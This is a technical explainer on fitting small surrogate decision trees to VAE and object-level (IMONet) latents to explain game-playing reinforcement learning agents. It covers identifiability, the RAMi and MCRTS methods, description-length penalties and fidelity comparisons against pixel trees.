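- The total error is 2m × 1/(8m²) = 1/(4m).

With one strip, the tree has two leaves and gets 25 percent of the states wrong. Reducing the error to 1 percent takes 25 strips and 50 leaves, and each further halving of the error doubles the number of leaves. The rotation destroys no information, and a single oblique split of the kind ORCAID uses would undo it, but the reader would then have to interpret a weighted sum of two latents.

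In a *disentangled* representation, each latent tracks one independent factor of variation. This solves the problem above, where the agent's choice depends on a single factor, but not the general problem. An encoder for Flappy Bird might have one latent for the bird's height and another for the height of the gap. Although these features would be perfectly disentangled, an agent that flaps whenever the bird is below the gap would have a diagonal boundary, and the tree would again need a staircase of splits. With a latent for the vertical distance between bird and pillar, like the one Liu and colleagues found, the tree would need only one split. Disentangling guarantees that the latent axes line up with the agent's decision boundaries only when each boundary depends on a single factor.

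### Why frames alone cannot fix the direction

The usual prior gives aligned latents and rotated ones the same density. For two latents, that density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the center, and rotation doesn't change that distance. A decoder that first rotates the latents back produces exactly the same frames. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to show that an ordinary VAE is not *identifiable*, meaning that training need not recover the same representation on every run.

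Locatello and colleagues prove more generally that, for any prior with two or more independent latents, infinitely many invertible transformations leave the distribution of the latents unchanged while making every new latent depend on every old one. The original model and the transformed one generate the same frames with the same probabilities, so a method that receives only frames cannot determine which is correct. Features that are disentangled with respect to one model's latents are entangled with respect to the other's. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that even infinite data would not help.

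The theorem applies to arbitrary data and to methods without built-in preferences, but VAEs have a built-in preference. Their encoder gives each latent its own standard deviation but cannot express correlated uncertainty between latents. *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) shows that this restriction, together with the sampling noise, favors latents that change the frame in perpendicular directions. The result resembles principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. *Independent Subspace Analysis for Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) shows the effect in a linear model, where rotating the latents away from the PCA directions leaves the probability of the data unchanged but loosens the lower bound that training maximizes.

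A VAE's axes therefore reflect what matters for reconstruction. Burgess and colleagues argue that latents align with factors that contribute different amounts to reconstruction. A ball's horizontal and vertical positions affect the pixels about equally, so by this argument the pressure that separates position from size would do little to favor horizontal and vertical axes over the two diagonals.

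The random seed also has a large effect on disentanglement. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets, using 50 seeds for each setting. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the seed accounted for the rest. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not reliably identify the runs with high scores. Retraining an encoder with a new seed could therefore change a surrogate tree's size and rules even if the agent stays the same.

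The same study tested whether disentangled features help gradient-boosted trees learn the true factors from few examples. Higher disentanglement scores did not reliably lead to faster learning. This doesn't settle whether a single readable tree would need fewer leaves, because gradient boosting adds up the outputs of many small trees and so has enough splits to approximate a slanted boundary in steps, which one small tree lacks.

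### A prior that depends on something observed

Khemakhem and colleagues make the latents identifiable by adding an observed variable u, such as a class label, a time index or an earlier observation, and letting the prior depend on it. The latents have to be independent for each value of u.

An invented example shows how this can rule out a rotation. In one stage of a game, the first latent has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1. In the next stage, the variances are swapped. After a 45-degree rotation, the new latents have a covariance of −1.5 in one stage and +1.5 in the other, which breaks the rule that latents must be independent within each stage. The covariances cancel if the two stages are pooled in equal amounts.

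The guarantee holds only if u takes at least nk + 1 distinct values, where n is the number of latents and k is the number of parameters that change for each, and these values alter the prior in sufficiently different ways. For example, ten latents whose means and variances both change require 21 values. Different latent values must also produce different frames once noise is removed. If the latents are normally distributed and only their means change, the rotation is still undetermined.

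When the conditions for the strongest result hold, a model with unlimited data recovers the latents, though their order may change and each may be rescaled separately. Neither change is a problem for a tree, because reordering only renames the features and a monotonic rescaling only moves the thresholds.

For games, Liu and colleagues condition the prior on the action and reward, which may take few values. Two actions and three possible rewards make at most six combinations, enough for two latents with changing means and variances but not for three. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so an encoder with more latents may still give consistent results, but experiments would have to show that it does.

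### Comparing latents across runs

The *mean correlation coefficient*, or MCC, measures how closely two sets of latents match on the same data. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute the correlation between each latent in the first set and each latent in the second.
2. Pair the latents one to one so that the total correlation, ignoring signs, is as high as possible.
3. Average the correlations of the pairs.

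Khemakhem and colleagues generated their own data, so they could compare the learned latents with the true ones. With five latents, their conditioned model had a mean correlation coefficient (MCC) above 95 percent. An ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and another variant all failed to recover the latents.

The true latents of a game are rarely available, so Liu and colleagues compared pairs of encoders from separate training runs. They used three runs for each of Flappy Bird, Space Invaders and Assault, and found no evidence that ordinary VAEs were identifiable. Conditioning on action and reward raised the MCC, and so did dividing the frame into objects.

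The MCC should be compared with a baseline that depends on the number of latents. In the 45-degree example, if the original latents are independent and vary equally, every correlation between an old latent and a new one is 0.71 in size, and so is the MCC. The MCC is that high even though one encoder allows a two-leaf tree and the other needs 50 leaves for 1 percent error. An even mixture of 16 latents would score only 0.25. Agreement between runs also shows only that the encoder is consistent, because two encoders can match perfectly and both leave out the ball.

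### How an encoder loses the ball

An 84-by-84 frame has 7,056 pixels, and a ball two pixels wide and two high covers four of them. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, omitting a white ball from a black background adds 4 to the squared error. A barely visible brightness error of 0.024 in every pixel adds about the same amount. Drawing the ball in the wrong place adds 8. A decoder that doesn't receive the ball's position therefore gets a lower error by leaving the ball out, or by smearing it faintly over all the places where it could be.

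Sending the position also adds to the loss. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of 400 places, specifying one takes log 400, or about 6 nats, and the loss multiplies this by β. If the decoder assumes a pixel variance of 1, omitting the ball adds only 4/2 = 2 nats, so the encoder reduces the loss by dropping it. With an assumed variance of 0.1, omitting the ball adds 20 nats. The encoder should then keep the ball at β = 1 but drop it at β = 4, when sending its position adds 24 nats. These figures don't depend on whether the agent needs the ball.

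Burgess and colleagues observed this kind of ranking in a controlled experiment. They gave a model the true position, size, shape and rotation of a white sprite on a black background, and raised the amount of information it could pass on from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, it passed on only the position. Size followed at about 6 nats, then shape, then rotation. Position came first because misplacing the only object in the image ruins the reconstruction. In a game with large moving enemies, the position of a tiny ball would come much later.

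Recent research on world models, which learn to predict how a game or scene will continue, describes the same conflict. *TaskSense* (2026) notes that decisions typically depend on a small fraction of the image, and that performance suffers when the relevant objects are small or surrounded by clutter. According to *Frozen Flows Forget* (2026), a robotics study, predictors trained on pixels have long tended to produce a blurry average of the possible outcomes. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) cites evidence that realistic images don't ensure success at the task, but also that visual details mattered in DIAMOND, an earlier world model.

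Reconstruction doesn't always lose small objects. *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens* (Agarwal, Andrews and Ebrahimi Kahou, 2024) trained an agent on compressed codes of 64-by-64 frames. After about two hours of game experience, it scored 41.9 in Breakout, compared with 30.5 for a human and 1.7 for random play. IRIS, an earlier agent that learned from reconstructed images, scored 83.7. An agent would struggle to reach such scores if the ball were missing from its input. The new agent scored far below the human level in Ms. Pac-Man, but the short training could explain that as easily as missing detail.

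*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the features of the two players in Atari Boxing. A decoder trained on 10,000 frames could redraw the players' positions from these features alone. The evidence consists of sample images, and the boxers are much larger than a ball. None of these studies fits a surrogate tree. A readable tree needs an encoder with few latents, which could lose objects that these systems kept.

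A researcher with access to the agent can check for such losses by giving it the reconstructed frames and counting how often its action changes. If the action rarely changes, even in states where the agent takes one of its less common actions, the latents have kept most of the information the agent needs to choose an action. Frequent changes are harder to interpret, because the agent may be reacting to blur that has nothing to do with the game.

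### Training on actions and outcomes

*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) builds a similar comparison into training. One loss penalizes any difference between the controller's action on the original image and its action on the reconstruction. Many images lead to the same action, so this loss only weakly constrains what the reconstruction contains. A second loss therefore compares pixels, with more weight on regions where covering a patch changes the controller's output, so a small ball can count for more than a large background.

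Other methods predict outcomes. *StarWM* (2026) learns partly by inferring which action led from one frame to the next, which draws its attention mechanism toward objects the player can control. It reconstructs only the regions this mechanism selects, and a variant also learns from the reward. *StarWM* clearly outperformed reconstruction-based models on scenes with visual distractions, but its attention uses an 8-by-8 grid, which can be too coarse for tiny objects.

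An encoder can also learn to predict the agent's action values or advantages, but a tree built on the resulting latents can then fail to explain the agent's choices. Suppose training produces a latent equal to the advantage of moving left minus that of moving right. A tree with one split on this latent would perfectly match an agent that chooses between the two moves, but its rule would be just "move left when left is better." The encoder would compute the whole policy, leaving the reader with another network to explain. Keeping a reconstruction loss makes this less likely, because the latents must then also describe the frame.

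### Discrete codes

A vector-quantized VAE, or VQ-VAE, replaces continuous latents with entries from a learned list called a codebook. The encoder outputs a vector E(x), and the model replaces it with the nearest entry, e_k:

k = argmin_j ‖E(x) − e_j‖

The decoder D then rebuilds the frame from that entry. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Vector Quantized Encoding*, give the loss as

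‖x − D(e)‖² + ‖sg[E(x)] − e‖² + β‖sg[e] − E(x)‖²

where e is the chosen entry and sg, for "stop-gradient," means that training treats the expression in brackets as fixed. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second moves the codebook entry toward the encoder's output, and the third moves the output toward the entry. Here β sets the strength of the third term and is unrelated to the KL weight.

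A tree has to treat the code as a label and test, for example, whether it equals 7. The code numbers have no meaningful order, so thresholds on them would work as badly as they did for the shuffled encoder of the 80-pixel row. With one code per frame, the tree needs at most as many leaves as there are codes, but someone has to work out what each code means. VQ-VAEs built for reconstruction usually assign separate codes to different parts of an image, and tests on those codes resemble pixel tests on a coarser grid.

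A VQ-VAE's codes have no axes to rotate, but two training runs may still group the frames differently. A VQ-VAE can also omit the ball, for the same reason as an ordinary VAE. Agarwal and colleagues add a perceptual loss, which encourages the encoder to capture high-level features as well as individual pixels.

Zhang and colleagues drop the reconstruction and train the codes to predict the agent's most likely action. In Cart Pole, the model used only some of the eight codes provided, and the states clustered tightly around those. Several codes can share an action, so different kinds of situation that lead to "move left" can have different codes. The input was four named quantities rather than pixels, and the evidence that the codes are easier to interpret comes from plots, not from tests with readers.

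The method also changes the agent, because the codes and the policy train together. With the strongest noise added to the inputs, the agent trained with the full method scored 440 on average, compared with 283 for the ordinary agent. To explain an existing agent this way, a researcher would have to freeze it and train only the codes. The surrogate would still need readable rules for which states belong to which code.

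## How are object-level latents combined with a search for small trees?

Represent and Mimic (RAMi), the method in Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper, works in two stages. First, a network called IMONet turns each frame into a few latent features per object, replacing the single VAE that encodes a whole frame at once. Then Monte Carlo Regression Tree Search (MCRTS) builds a regression tree on those features to approximate the agent's advantages. It replaces CART, which optimizes only one split at a time.

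### MONet: one VAE applied to each object

IMONet builds on MONet (Multi-Object Network), which Burgess, Matthey and colleagues (2019) trained on images without labels marking the objects. MONet comes from the same DeepMind group as the β-VAE study.

An attention network divides the image among K *slots*. Each slot has a mask, which gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1. A VAE then encodes the image once per slot, using that slot's mask. All the slots share one VAE, so what it learns about drawing one object helps it draw the others.

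The attention network fills the slots in order and keeps track of how much of each pixel is still unassigned. This remainder, the *scope* s, starts at 1 everywhere. At step k the network outputs a fraction α_k for each pixel, and then

m_k = s_{k−1} × α_k

s_k = s_{k−1} × (1 − α_k)

where m_k is the mask. The last slot takes whatever remains, so the masks add up to 1 at every pixel. Suppose there are three slots, and the network assigns 10 percent of a pixel on the bird to the first. The scope falls to 0.9. If the network assigns 20 percent of that to the second slot, the second mask has a weight of 0.18 there and the third has 0.72.

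For each slot, the encoder produces means and standard deviations for 16 latents. The decoder draws that part of the scene and also redraws its mask. Training minimizes

−log Σ_k m_k p(x | z_k) + β × KL(latents) + γ × KL(masks)

The first term is the reconstruction error, with each slot weighted by its mask. The second is the usual VAE penalty, summed over the slots. The third penalizes any difference between the attention network's masks and the redrawn ones. Burgess and colleagues set both β and γ to 0.5.

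Burgess and colleagues expected the masks to settle on objects, even though the loss doesn't refer to them, because a network of limited size should reconstruct several simple, similar things better than one complicated scene. They tested this by supplying the masks themselves for computer-drawn rooms with one to three visible objects. With a correct mask for each object and surface, the reconstruction error was much lower than when the VAE encoded the whole image in one pass, which blurred objects and lost a magenta one entirely. Masks from a different room gave the highest error. The KL penalty was about the same for correct masks and for the single pass, so the improvement didn't come from sending more information.

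MONet's decoder assumes a pixel standard deviation of 0.11 in the foreground slots, so omitting a white four-pixel ball from a black background adds 4/(2 × 0.11²), or about 165 nats, to the loss. Encoding which of 400 positions the ball occupies takes about 6 nats, which the loss weights by 0.5, so it adds only about 3 nats. The loss therefore strongly favors keeping the ball, although training may still fail to find a solution that keeps it.

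*Benchmarking Unsupervised Object Representations for Video Sequences* (2020) describes MONet as a model for static images. Burgess and colleagues did not try MONet on video, though they expected motion to make objects easier to separate. They also left natural images, and large images with many objects, for later work.

### IMONet: adding the action and the reward

IMONet (Identifiable Multi-Object Network) keeps MONet's masks and three-part loss but gives the VAE two more inputs, the action a and the reward r recorded with each frame. Liu and colleagues call the network IDOE in their supplement. The encoder for slot k becomes q(z_k | s, a, r, m_k), where s is the frame, and the prior becomes p(z_k | a, r). Under this prior, the latents are independent and normally distributed given a and r.

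This is Khemakhem and colleagues' method for making latents identifiable, with action and reward as the observed variable. Liu and colleagues want identifiable latents because they interpret the tree's splits causally, and if the encoder found different latents on each run, the causal relations could differ too.

Conditioning only the encoder on the extra variable would not be enough for the theorem to apply. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) notes that a conditional VAE usually keeps the standard normal prior, even though its encoder receives the extra variable. That prior leaves the rotation problem of an ordinary VAE unsolved.

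IMONet conditions on action and reward and divides the frame into objects, the two changes that raised the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) above an ordinary VAE's. Liu and colleagues plot the scores over training for each game, but they do not say in the text whether a conditional VAE, which makes only the first change, scores higher than MONet, which makes only the second.

The higher scores warrant caution for two reasons. First, when both means and variances change, the theorem requires 33 distinct combinations of action and reward for the 16 latents of one slot and 97 for all 48 latents, but Flappy Bird has at most six. Second, two conditioned encoders receive the same actions and rewards, so any latents that merely copy these inputs will correlate across runs. The higher MCC could therefore come partly from the shared inputs, even if the encoders don't represent the image more similarly.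 Shuffling the actions and rewards before encoding the test frames would show how much they contribute.

### From 49,152 numbers to 48

Each frame in the experiments has 128 by 128 pixels in three color channels, or 49,152 values. IMONet reduces these by a factor of 1,024 to 48 latents, with 16 in each of three slots. Liu and colleagues looked at the games and chose the smallest number of slots that gave a satisfactory reconstruction.

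A slot can therefore hold more than one object. Space Invaders has rows of aliens, a ship and barriers, so with three slots, some objects have to share a slot. The paper describes the Flappy Bird slots as background, pillars and bird, but a diagram made for the human evaluation labels one of them "Bird and part of a pillar." This probably explains how a latent in the bird's slot can track the vertical distance to a pillar. A mask containing only the bird might have produced a latent for the bird's height instead, which is harder for a tree to use.

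The tree receives a sample of the latents from every slot, joined into one list, together with the action and the reward. *Representation Matters* (2020), a robotics study, built its feature vector from MONet in a similar way, with six slots of 16 latents. It raised β to 5, ten times the value in RAMi, to encourage disentangling within each slot. Joining the slots relies on them keeping their order. If the bird moved from the third slot to the second, the same feature would describe a different object, so a threshold on it would no longer have a consistent meaning.

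The action has to be an input because one tree predicts the advantage of every action. A reader can compare "up" with "down" in the same frame by changing the action and looking at the two predictions. But IMONet's encoder also receives the action, so changing it may change the latents too.

The reward causes a larger problem, since it becomes known only after the action. Anyone applying the tree to a new frame has to guess it. It may also give away part of the answer. The agents for Space Invaders and Assault estimate V but not Q, and for such agents Liu and colleagues give the advantage as

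V(s′) + r − V(s)

where s′ is the next state. If this r is the recorded reward, the tree receives one part of its own target as an input. A split on whether the reward is at least 1 could then predict high advantages accurately while explaining nothing about the frame. Liu and colleagues describe the inputs of the pixel trees as states and actions only, so the reward could also give RAMi an edge over them that has nothing to do with its latents. Refitting RAMi's tree without the reward, on latents from an encoder that doesn't receive it either, would show whether this matters.

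### The information bottleneck

RAMi's objective comes from the *information bottleneck*, a principle for compressing an input while keeping what it reveals about some target. It uses mutual information, I(A, B), the average number of bits that learning A reveals about B. Liu and colleagues maximize

I(Φ, Y) − λ × I(Φ, X)

where Φ is the tree, Y the agent's advantages, X the input and λ a weight. The first term rewards fidelity, and the second penalizes keeping detail about the input.

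In the example with a row of 80 pixels, we can treat the leaf that a state reaches as a compressed description of the state. The agent moves left for half of the positions and right for the other half, so its action carries 1 bit. The tree with one split on the ball's coordinate has two equally likely leaves, and knowing the leaf gives 1 bit about the action and 1 bit about the position. The pixel tree has 41 leaves, 40 of which hold a single position each. Knowing its leaf also gives 1 bit about the action, but 3.7 bits about the position. With λ = 0.05, the coordinate tree scores 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.95 and the pixel tree scores 1 − 0.05 × 3.7 = 0.82.

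Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real games, so Liu and colleagues derive a lower bound. It combines the VAE's evidence lower bound, a penalty for the tree and its errors, and an entropy term that discourages settling on one tree too early. IMONet handles the first part and MCRTS handles the second.

The agent's advantages appear only in the penalty for errors, so IMONet trains without them and, like an ordinary VAE, can drop details that the agent needs. The reconstruction term doesn't follow from the bottleneck. The derivation adds it on the grounds that the bound still holds because a log probability is negative. This can fail for continuous pixel values, because a density can exceed 1. For example, a normal distribution with MONet's background standard deviation of 0.09 has a peak density of 4.4.

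### How many bits does a tree cost?

The search scores a tree and its errors by the *minimum description length* principle, which treats learning as sending a short message. A sender and a receiver both have the latents for every recorded state, but only the sender knows the advantages. The sender transmits a tree, then the corrections to its predictions. A larger tree takes longer to transmit but shortens the corrections, and the best tree minimizes the total length.

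To transmit the structure, the sender writes 1 for every split and 0 for every leaf, going down the left branch before the right. A tree with a split at the root, another split on its left and three leaves becomes 11000. The cost in bits is

L_p = log₂[(2L − 1)² / (L^(3/2) × (L − 1)^(1/2))] + (2L − 1) × H(L / (2L − 1))

plus a remainder that shrinks as the tree grows. Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is one half.

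The paper defines L as the number of splits, but the formula fits L leaves. A tree with L leaves has L − 1 splits and so 2L − 1 nodes, whereas a tree with L splits would have 2L + 1. The mistake changes the cost by only about 2 bits. With L as the number of leaves, the formula gives:

| Leaves | Nodes | Tree cost in bits | Cost after weighting by λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 119 | 121 | 6.05 |
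| 1,000 | 1,999 | 2,001 | 100.05 |

For trees of this size, the description length is almost exactly 2L + 1 bits. Splits and leaves are about equally common, so each symbol in the string takes about 1 bit, and each additional leaf adds two symbols, one for the leaf and one for a split.

The formula covers only the pattern of ones and zeros. A complete message would also include the feature and threshold at each split and the prediction at each leaf. Identifying one of 48 latents takes 5.6 bits, while identifying one of 49,152 pixel values takes 15.6. RAMi's cost treats the two alike, so it measures a tree's size but not how many bits its tests take to specify.

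### Weighing size against errors

For the errors, RAMi uses the logarithm of the average variance left in the leaves:

L_q = log Σ_i (n_i/N) × σ_i²

where n_i is the number of states in leaf i, N the total and σ_i² the variance of the advantages in that leaf. In the ten-state paddle example, the split at −3 reduced the average variance from 8.2 to 2.2. With logarithms to base 2, L_q falls from 3.04 to 1.14, a gain of 1.9.

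An extra leaf adds about 2 bits, or 0.1 after weighting. A split therefore improves the total only if it lowers L_q by more than 0.1, which means removing about 7 percent of the remaining variance. Because this threshold is a percentage, the scale of a game's rewards doesn't affect it.

The published trees don't fit this rule. RAMi's tree for Flappy Bird has 62 leaves and so 61 splits. If each split had removed 7 percent of the remaining variance, less than 2 percent would be left, but the reported variance reduction of 0.0853 and RMSE of 0.134 imply that about 17 percent is left. By the printed formulas, the tree reduces the error term by about 2.5 but adds a penalty of 6.25, so a much smaller tree should have scored better. The software may scale the two terms differently or stop by another rule.

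Description length gives the penalty its form, but the theory doesn't determine λ, which sets how strongly the penalty favors small trees. A sender transmits the tree once for all the training examples, so with the 40,000 examples in these experiments, a tree of 1,000 leaves would add only 0.05 bits per example. Liu and colleagues' bound instead adds the whole weighted tree cost, which is 100 for the same tree, to the average error. They criticize earlier methods for limiting tree size through settings such as a maximum depth, but they also chose λ by experiment.

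### Monte Carlo Regression Tree Search

MCRTS adapts a search method best known from board-game programs, which explores promising sequences of moves more often than poor ones. In MCRTS, each move adds one split to the surrogate tree.

The search has its own tree, which is easy to confuse with the surrogate. Each node in the search tree represents an unfinished surrogate and holds its division of all the recorded states into groups. Each edge adds one split, so a path from the root builds up one candidate surrogate.

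The search repeats four phases, and each repetition is called a play:

1. *Selection.* Starting from the current surrogate, follow the edge with the highest upper confidence bound at each node until reaching the end of a path.
2. *Evaluation.* Score the surrogate at that point with −L_q − λL_p.
3. *Expansion.* Add new edges there, one for each of up to ten possible next splits.
4. *Backup.* Add the score to the running average of every edge along the path, and increase each edge's visit count by one.

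The upper confidence bound for a split in play m is

average score + c × √(log(m − 1) / (visits + 1))

The second part is a bonus for splits that the search has seldom tried. Suppose one split has an average score of 2.00 after 59 visits, and another has 1.98 after 4 visits. In play 101, with c = 0.1 and natural logarithms, their bounds are 2.03 and 2.08, so the search tries the second. If that play scores 2.18, the second split's average rises to (4 × 1.98 + 2.18)/5 = 2.02. With c = 0.01, the bounds would have been 2.003 and 1.990, and the search would have chosen the first split. Liu and colleagues used 0.1 for Flappy Bird and 0.01 for the two Atari games.

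After every 200 plays, MCRTS commits the most visited split to the surrogate, discards the alternatives, and continues the search from there. A tree with 61 splits therefore takes 12,200 plays.

### What looking ahead can and cannot find

Greedy splitting fails when two features are useful only together. Suppose the ball and the paddle are each equally often on the left and right of the screen, independently of each other. Staying still has an advantage of +1 when they are on the same side and −1 when they are on opposite sides. Splitting on either object's side leaves an average advantage of 0 in both groups and doesn't reduce the variance. CART may therefore stop, or it may split on an irrelevant feature that happens to reduce the variance slightly in the data.

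Splitting on the ball's side and then on the paddle's side within each group produces four leaves and removes all the variance. MCRTS can find this tree because the high scores of the later splits raise the first split's average score.

This depends on the first split being among the ten candidates. If the search picked candidates by their immediate gain, it could exclude that split. The backup step also averages all the scores below a split, so a split with one excellent continuation and many poor ones can have a mediocre average until the search has visited the excellent one often. Like CART, MCRTS never revises a split after choosing it. The procedure guarantees only a good tree among those it tried, although Liu and colleagues call the result the optimal tree.

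Their experiments support the value of the search. On the same IMONet latents for Flappy Bird, CART grew 204 leaves and MCRTS 62. Part of that gap comes from the stopping rules, since CART was limited mainly by a minimum of ten states per leaf and had no penalty for size. MCRTS also did better at equal numbers of leaves, which is a fairer comparison. Its trees could even outperform greedy trees that had a linear model in every leaf.

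### Why MCRTS did not run on pixels

MCRTS takes longer than the other methods to choose a split. Liu and colleagues ran it on 16 processors and did not report a comparison of running times, because the other methods can't use parallel processors in the same way.

The search is slow on latents but impractical on pixels because there are far more pixel features to examine. If each play examines every feature once, 200 plays on 48 latents require 9,600 examinations per committed split. That is fewer than the 49,152 that CART needs to choose its first split on pixels. On pixels, 200 plays would require about 9.8 million examinations per split. Liu and colleagues call running this search on pixels computationally intractable and leave it out. As a result, RAMi's tree differs from every pixel tree it is compared with in both features and search method.

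### TREVIS searches a latent space of trees

*Learning Sparse Decision Trees via Transformer Variational Auto-Encoders* (Fidone, Cascione and Guidotti, 2026) presents TREVIS, which also combines a VAE with a search for small trees. Its VAE encodes whole decision trees, so each point in the latent space stands for one tree. In RAMi, the VAE encodes game frames, and the tree tests the resulting latents. TREVIS trees test the ordinary columns of a data table, such as age or income, and the paper's experiments involve no agents or images.

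TREVIS writes each tree as a sequence, much like RAMi's string of ones and zeros but with the feature and threshold included at every split. For each data set, it trains a VAE on 20,000 randomly built trees of depth one to five. A second network learns to predict a tree's score from its 60 latents, where the score is

F1 − λ × (number of leaves)

and F1 is a measure of classification accuracy. Fidone and colleagues call this second network a "surrogate model," though it imitates a scoring function and not an agent. TREVIS then draws 50,000 random points in the latent space and moves each one a few steps in the direction that raises the predicted score. It decodes the 500 most promising points into trees, computes their true scores and keeps the best.

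Across 18 data sets, with features reduced to a limited set of yes-or-no tests, TREVIS averaged an F1 of 0.841 with 8.9 leaves, compared with 0.832 and 11.9 leaves for CART. GOSDT, a slower method that searches for near-optimal trees, also scored 0.841 but used 11.1 leaves. On the original continuous features, TREVIS produced smaller trees, averaging 5.7 leaves, but its F1 fell to 0.807, below CART's 0.832. TREVIS took about eight minutes per data set on the reduced features, while CART took a small fraction of a second.

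TREVIS could in principle replace MCRTS, with IMONet's latents as the columns of the table. It would first have to be adapted to predict numerical advantages instead of classes. Its depth limit of five allows at most 32 leaves, about half as many as RAMi's Flappy Bird tree has. IMONet's latents are also continuous, and on continuous features TREVIS produced smaller but less accurate trees.

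## Does fidelity rise or fall when latent features replace pixels?

A latent feature computed from a frame cannot contain information that the frame lacks, so with unlimited data, a tree of unlimited size does at least as well on pixels as on latents. But a readable tree is small, and it may fit the agent better on latents because it needs fewer splits to reach the relevant information. The main direct comparison, by Liu and colleagues (2021), contains examples of both outcomes.

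### Encoder loss and tree error

Let X be the frame, Z its latent features, Y the agent's advantage for some action, and T(Z) the tree's prediction. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − T(Z))²] = E[Var(Y | Z)] + E[(E[Y | Z] − T(Z))²]

The first part is the *encoder loss*. If two frames have the same latents but different advantages, no tree on those latents can distinguish them. The second part is the *tree error*, the gap between the tree's predictions and the best possible predictions from the latents.

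For a tree on pixels, X replaces Z in the formula, and the loss term is zero if the frame and the action fully determine the advantage. For latents computed from the frame alone, the term is at least as large as it is for pixels, because merging frames never reduces the variation among them. Sampling from the encoder, as a VAE does in training, can't reduce the term either.

The game with a single row of 80 pixels shows how the two parts trade off. Suppose moving left has an advantage of +1 when the ball is in the left half and −1 when it is in the right half, so the variance is 1. A crude encoder outputs only which of five 16-pixel blocks contains the ball. The middle block has eight positions in each half, so the variance of the advantage within it is 1. This block covers a fifth of the positions, so the encoder loss is 0.2. Two splits separate the middle block from the blocks to its left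 and right, which reduces the tree error to zero.

A pixel tree has no encoder loss, but with k splits its tree error is (80 − 2k)/(80 − k):

| Splits | Error on pixels | Error on block number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| 36 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 40 | 0 | 0.20 |

The crude latent is far better for a tree with two splits but worse for one with 36 or more, so whether fidelity rises or falls depends on tree size as well as the encoder.

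### Information that a small tree can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put this idea in general terms. Their example is an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so by the standard measure, mutual information, it reveals as much as the plain text. For a reader who can't break the code, decryption adds usable information even though it adds nothing to the mutual information. They define the usable information in X about Y as

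I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where V is the set of predictors allowed, H_V(Y | X) is the lowest expected log loss that any of them achieves with X as input, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest they achieve without it.

Xu and colleagues show that when V contains linear models with normally distributed errors of a fixed size, usable information equals the variance the best linear model explains. By the same algebra, for trees with at most L leaves, it equals the largest variance reduction such a tree can achieve. For three-leaf trees in the 80-pixel game, usable information is 0.03 for the pixels and 0.8 for the block number.

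An encoder can also make information less usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation may contain a lot of information about a target in a form too nonlinear for a linear predictor to use. An encoder that numbers the ball positions in shuffled order causes the same problem for trees. Its encoder loss is zero, but a small tree on its output has a large error.

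Encoder loss can be large in practice because ordinary autoencoders aren't trained on the agent's decisions. *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a review, gives two reasons why agents often don't use autoencoders directly, one of which is that the reconstruction loss often has nothing to do with the features that matter for control.

The pixel tree can lose its theoretical advantage in two ways. With limited data, CART may find pixels that separate the training states only by chance, and it finds more of them as it searches more pixels. A large pixel tree can then match the agent less well than the latent tree does on new states. The latent tree may also receive information that isn't in the frame, which can let it match the agent better than any tree that sees only the frame's pixels.

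### The 2021 comparison

Liu and colleagues explained three agents. The Flappy Bird agent was a deep Q-network, which estimates action values. The Space Invaders and Assault agents used A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), which learns a policy and state values. For each game, they recorded 50,000 steps of play and used 80 percent for training and 10 percent each for validation and testing. They ran the experiment five times.

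The table below compares trees fitted to pixels, to the latents of an ordinary VAE, and to the object-level latents of IMONet, which encodes parts of the scene separately. Each cell gives the variance reduction (higher is better), followed by the number of leaves. "Search" is the paper's Monte Carlo method, which looks ahead before choosing a split.

| Input and method | Flappy Bird | Space Invaders | Assault |
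|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, CART | 0.0851 / 1,007 | 0.0496 / 705 | 0.0479 / 642 |
| VAE, CART | 0.0725 / 212 | 0.0399 / 507 | 0.0515 / 448 |
| IMONet, CART | 0.0823 / 204 | 0.0521 / 375 | 0.0567 / 315 |
| VAE, search | 0.0783 / 61 | 0.0482 / 85 | 0.0658 / 85 |
| IMONet, search | 0.0853 / 62 | 0.0537 / 76 | 0.0753 / 83 |

The three CART rows use the same learning method on different features. Replacing pixels with VAE latents reduced the score by 15 percent in Flappy Bird and 20 percent in Space Invaders, but raised it by 8 percent in Assault. Replacing pixels with IMONet latents reduced the score by 3 percent in Flappy Bird, but raised it by 5 percent in Space Invaders and 18 percent in Assault. The trees trained on IMONet latents had between a fifth and about half as many leaves as the pixel trees.

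Liu and colleagues also tested three other learners on all three inputs. One was a version of VIPER that predicts advantages, and the other two were kinds of tree with a linear model in each leaf. With CART included, there are 12 comparisons with pixels for each type of latent. The VAE latents scored lower than pixels in nine. The IMONet latents scored higher than pixels in seven, and four of the other five were from Flappy Bird. The IMONet latents scored higher than the VAE latents in every game with every method, including the search.

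### What the search adds

The search improved the score on both kinds of latent in every game. In Flappy Bird, switching from CART to the search added 0.0058 on VAE latents, while switching from VAE to IMONet latents added 0.0098 under CART. In Assault, the search added more (0.0143) than the object-level latents did (0.0052).

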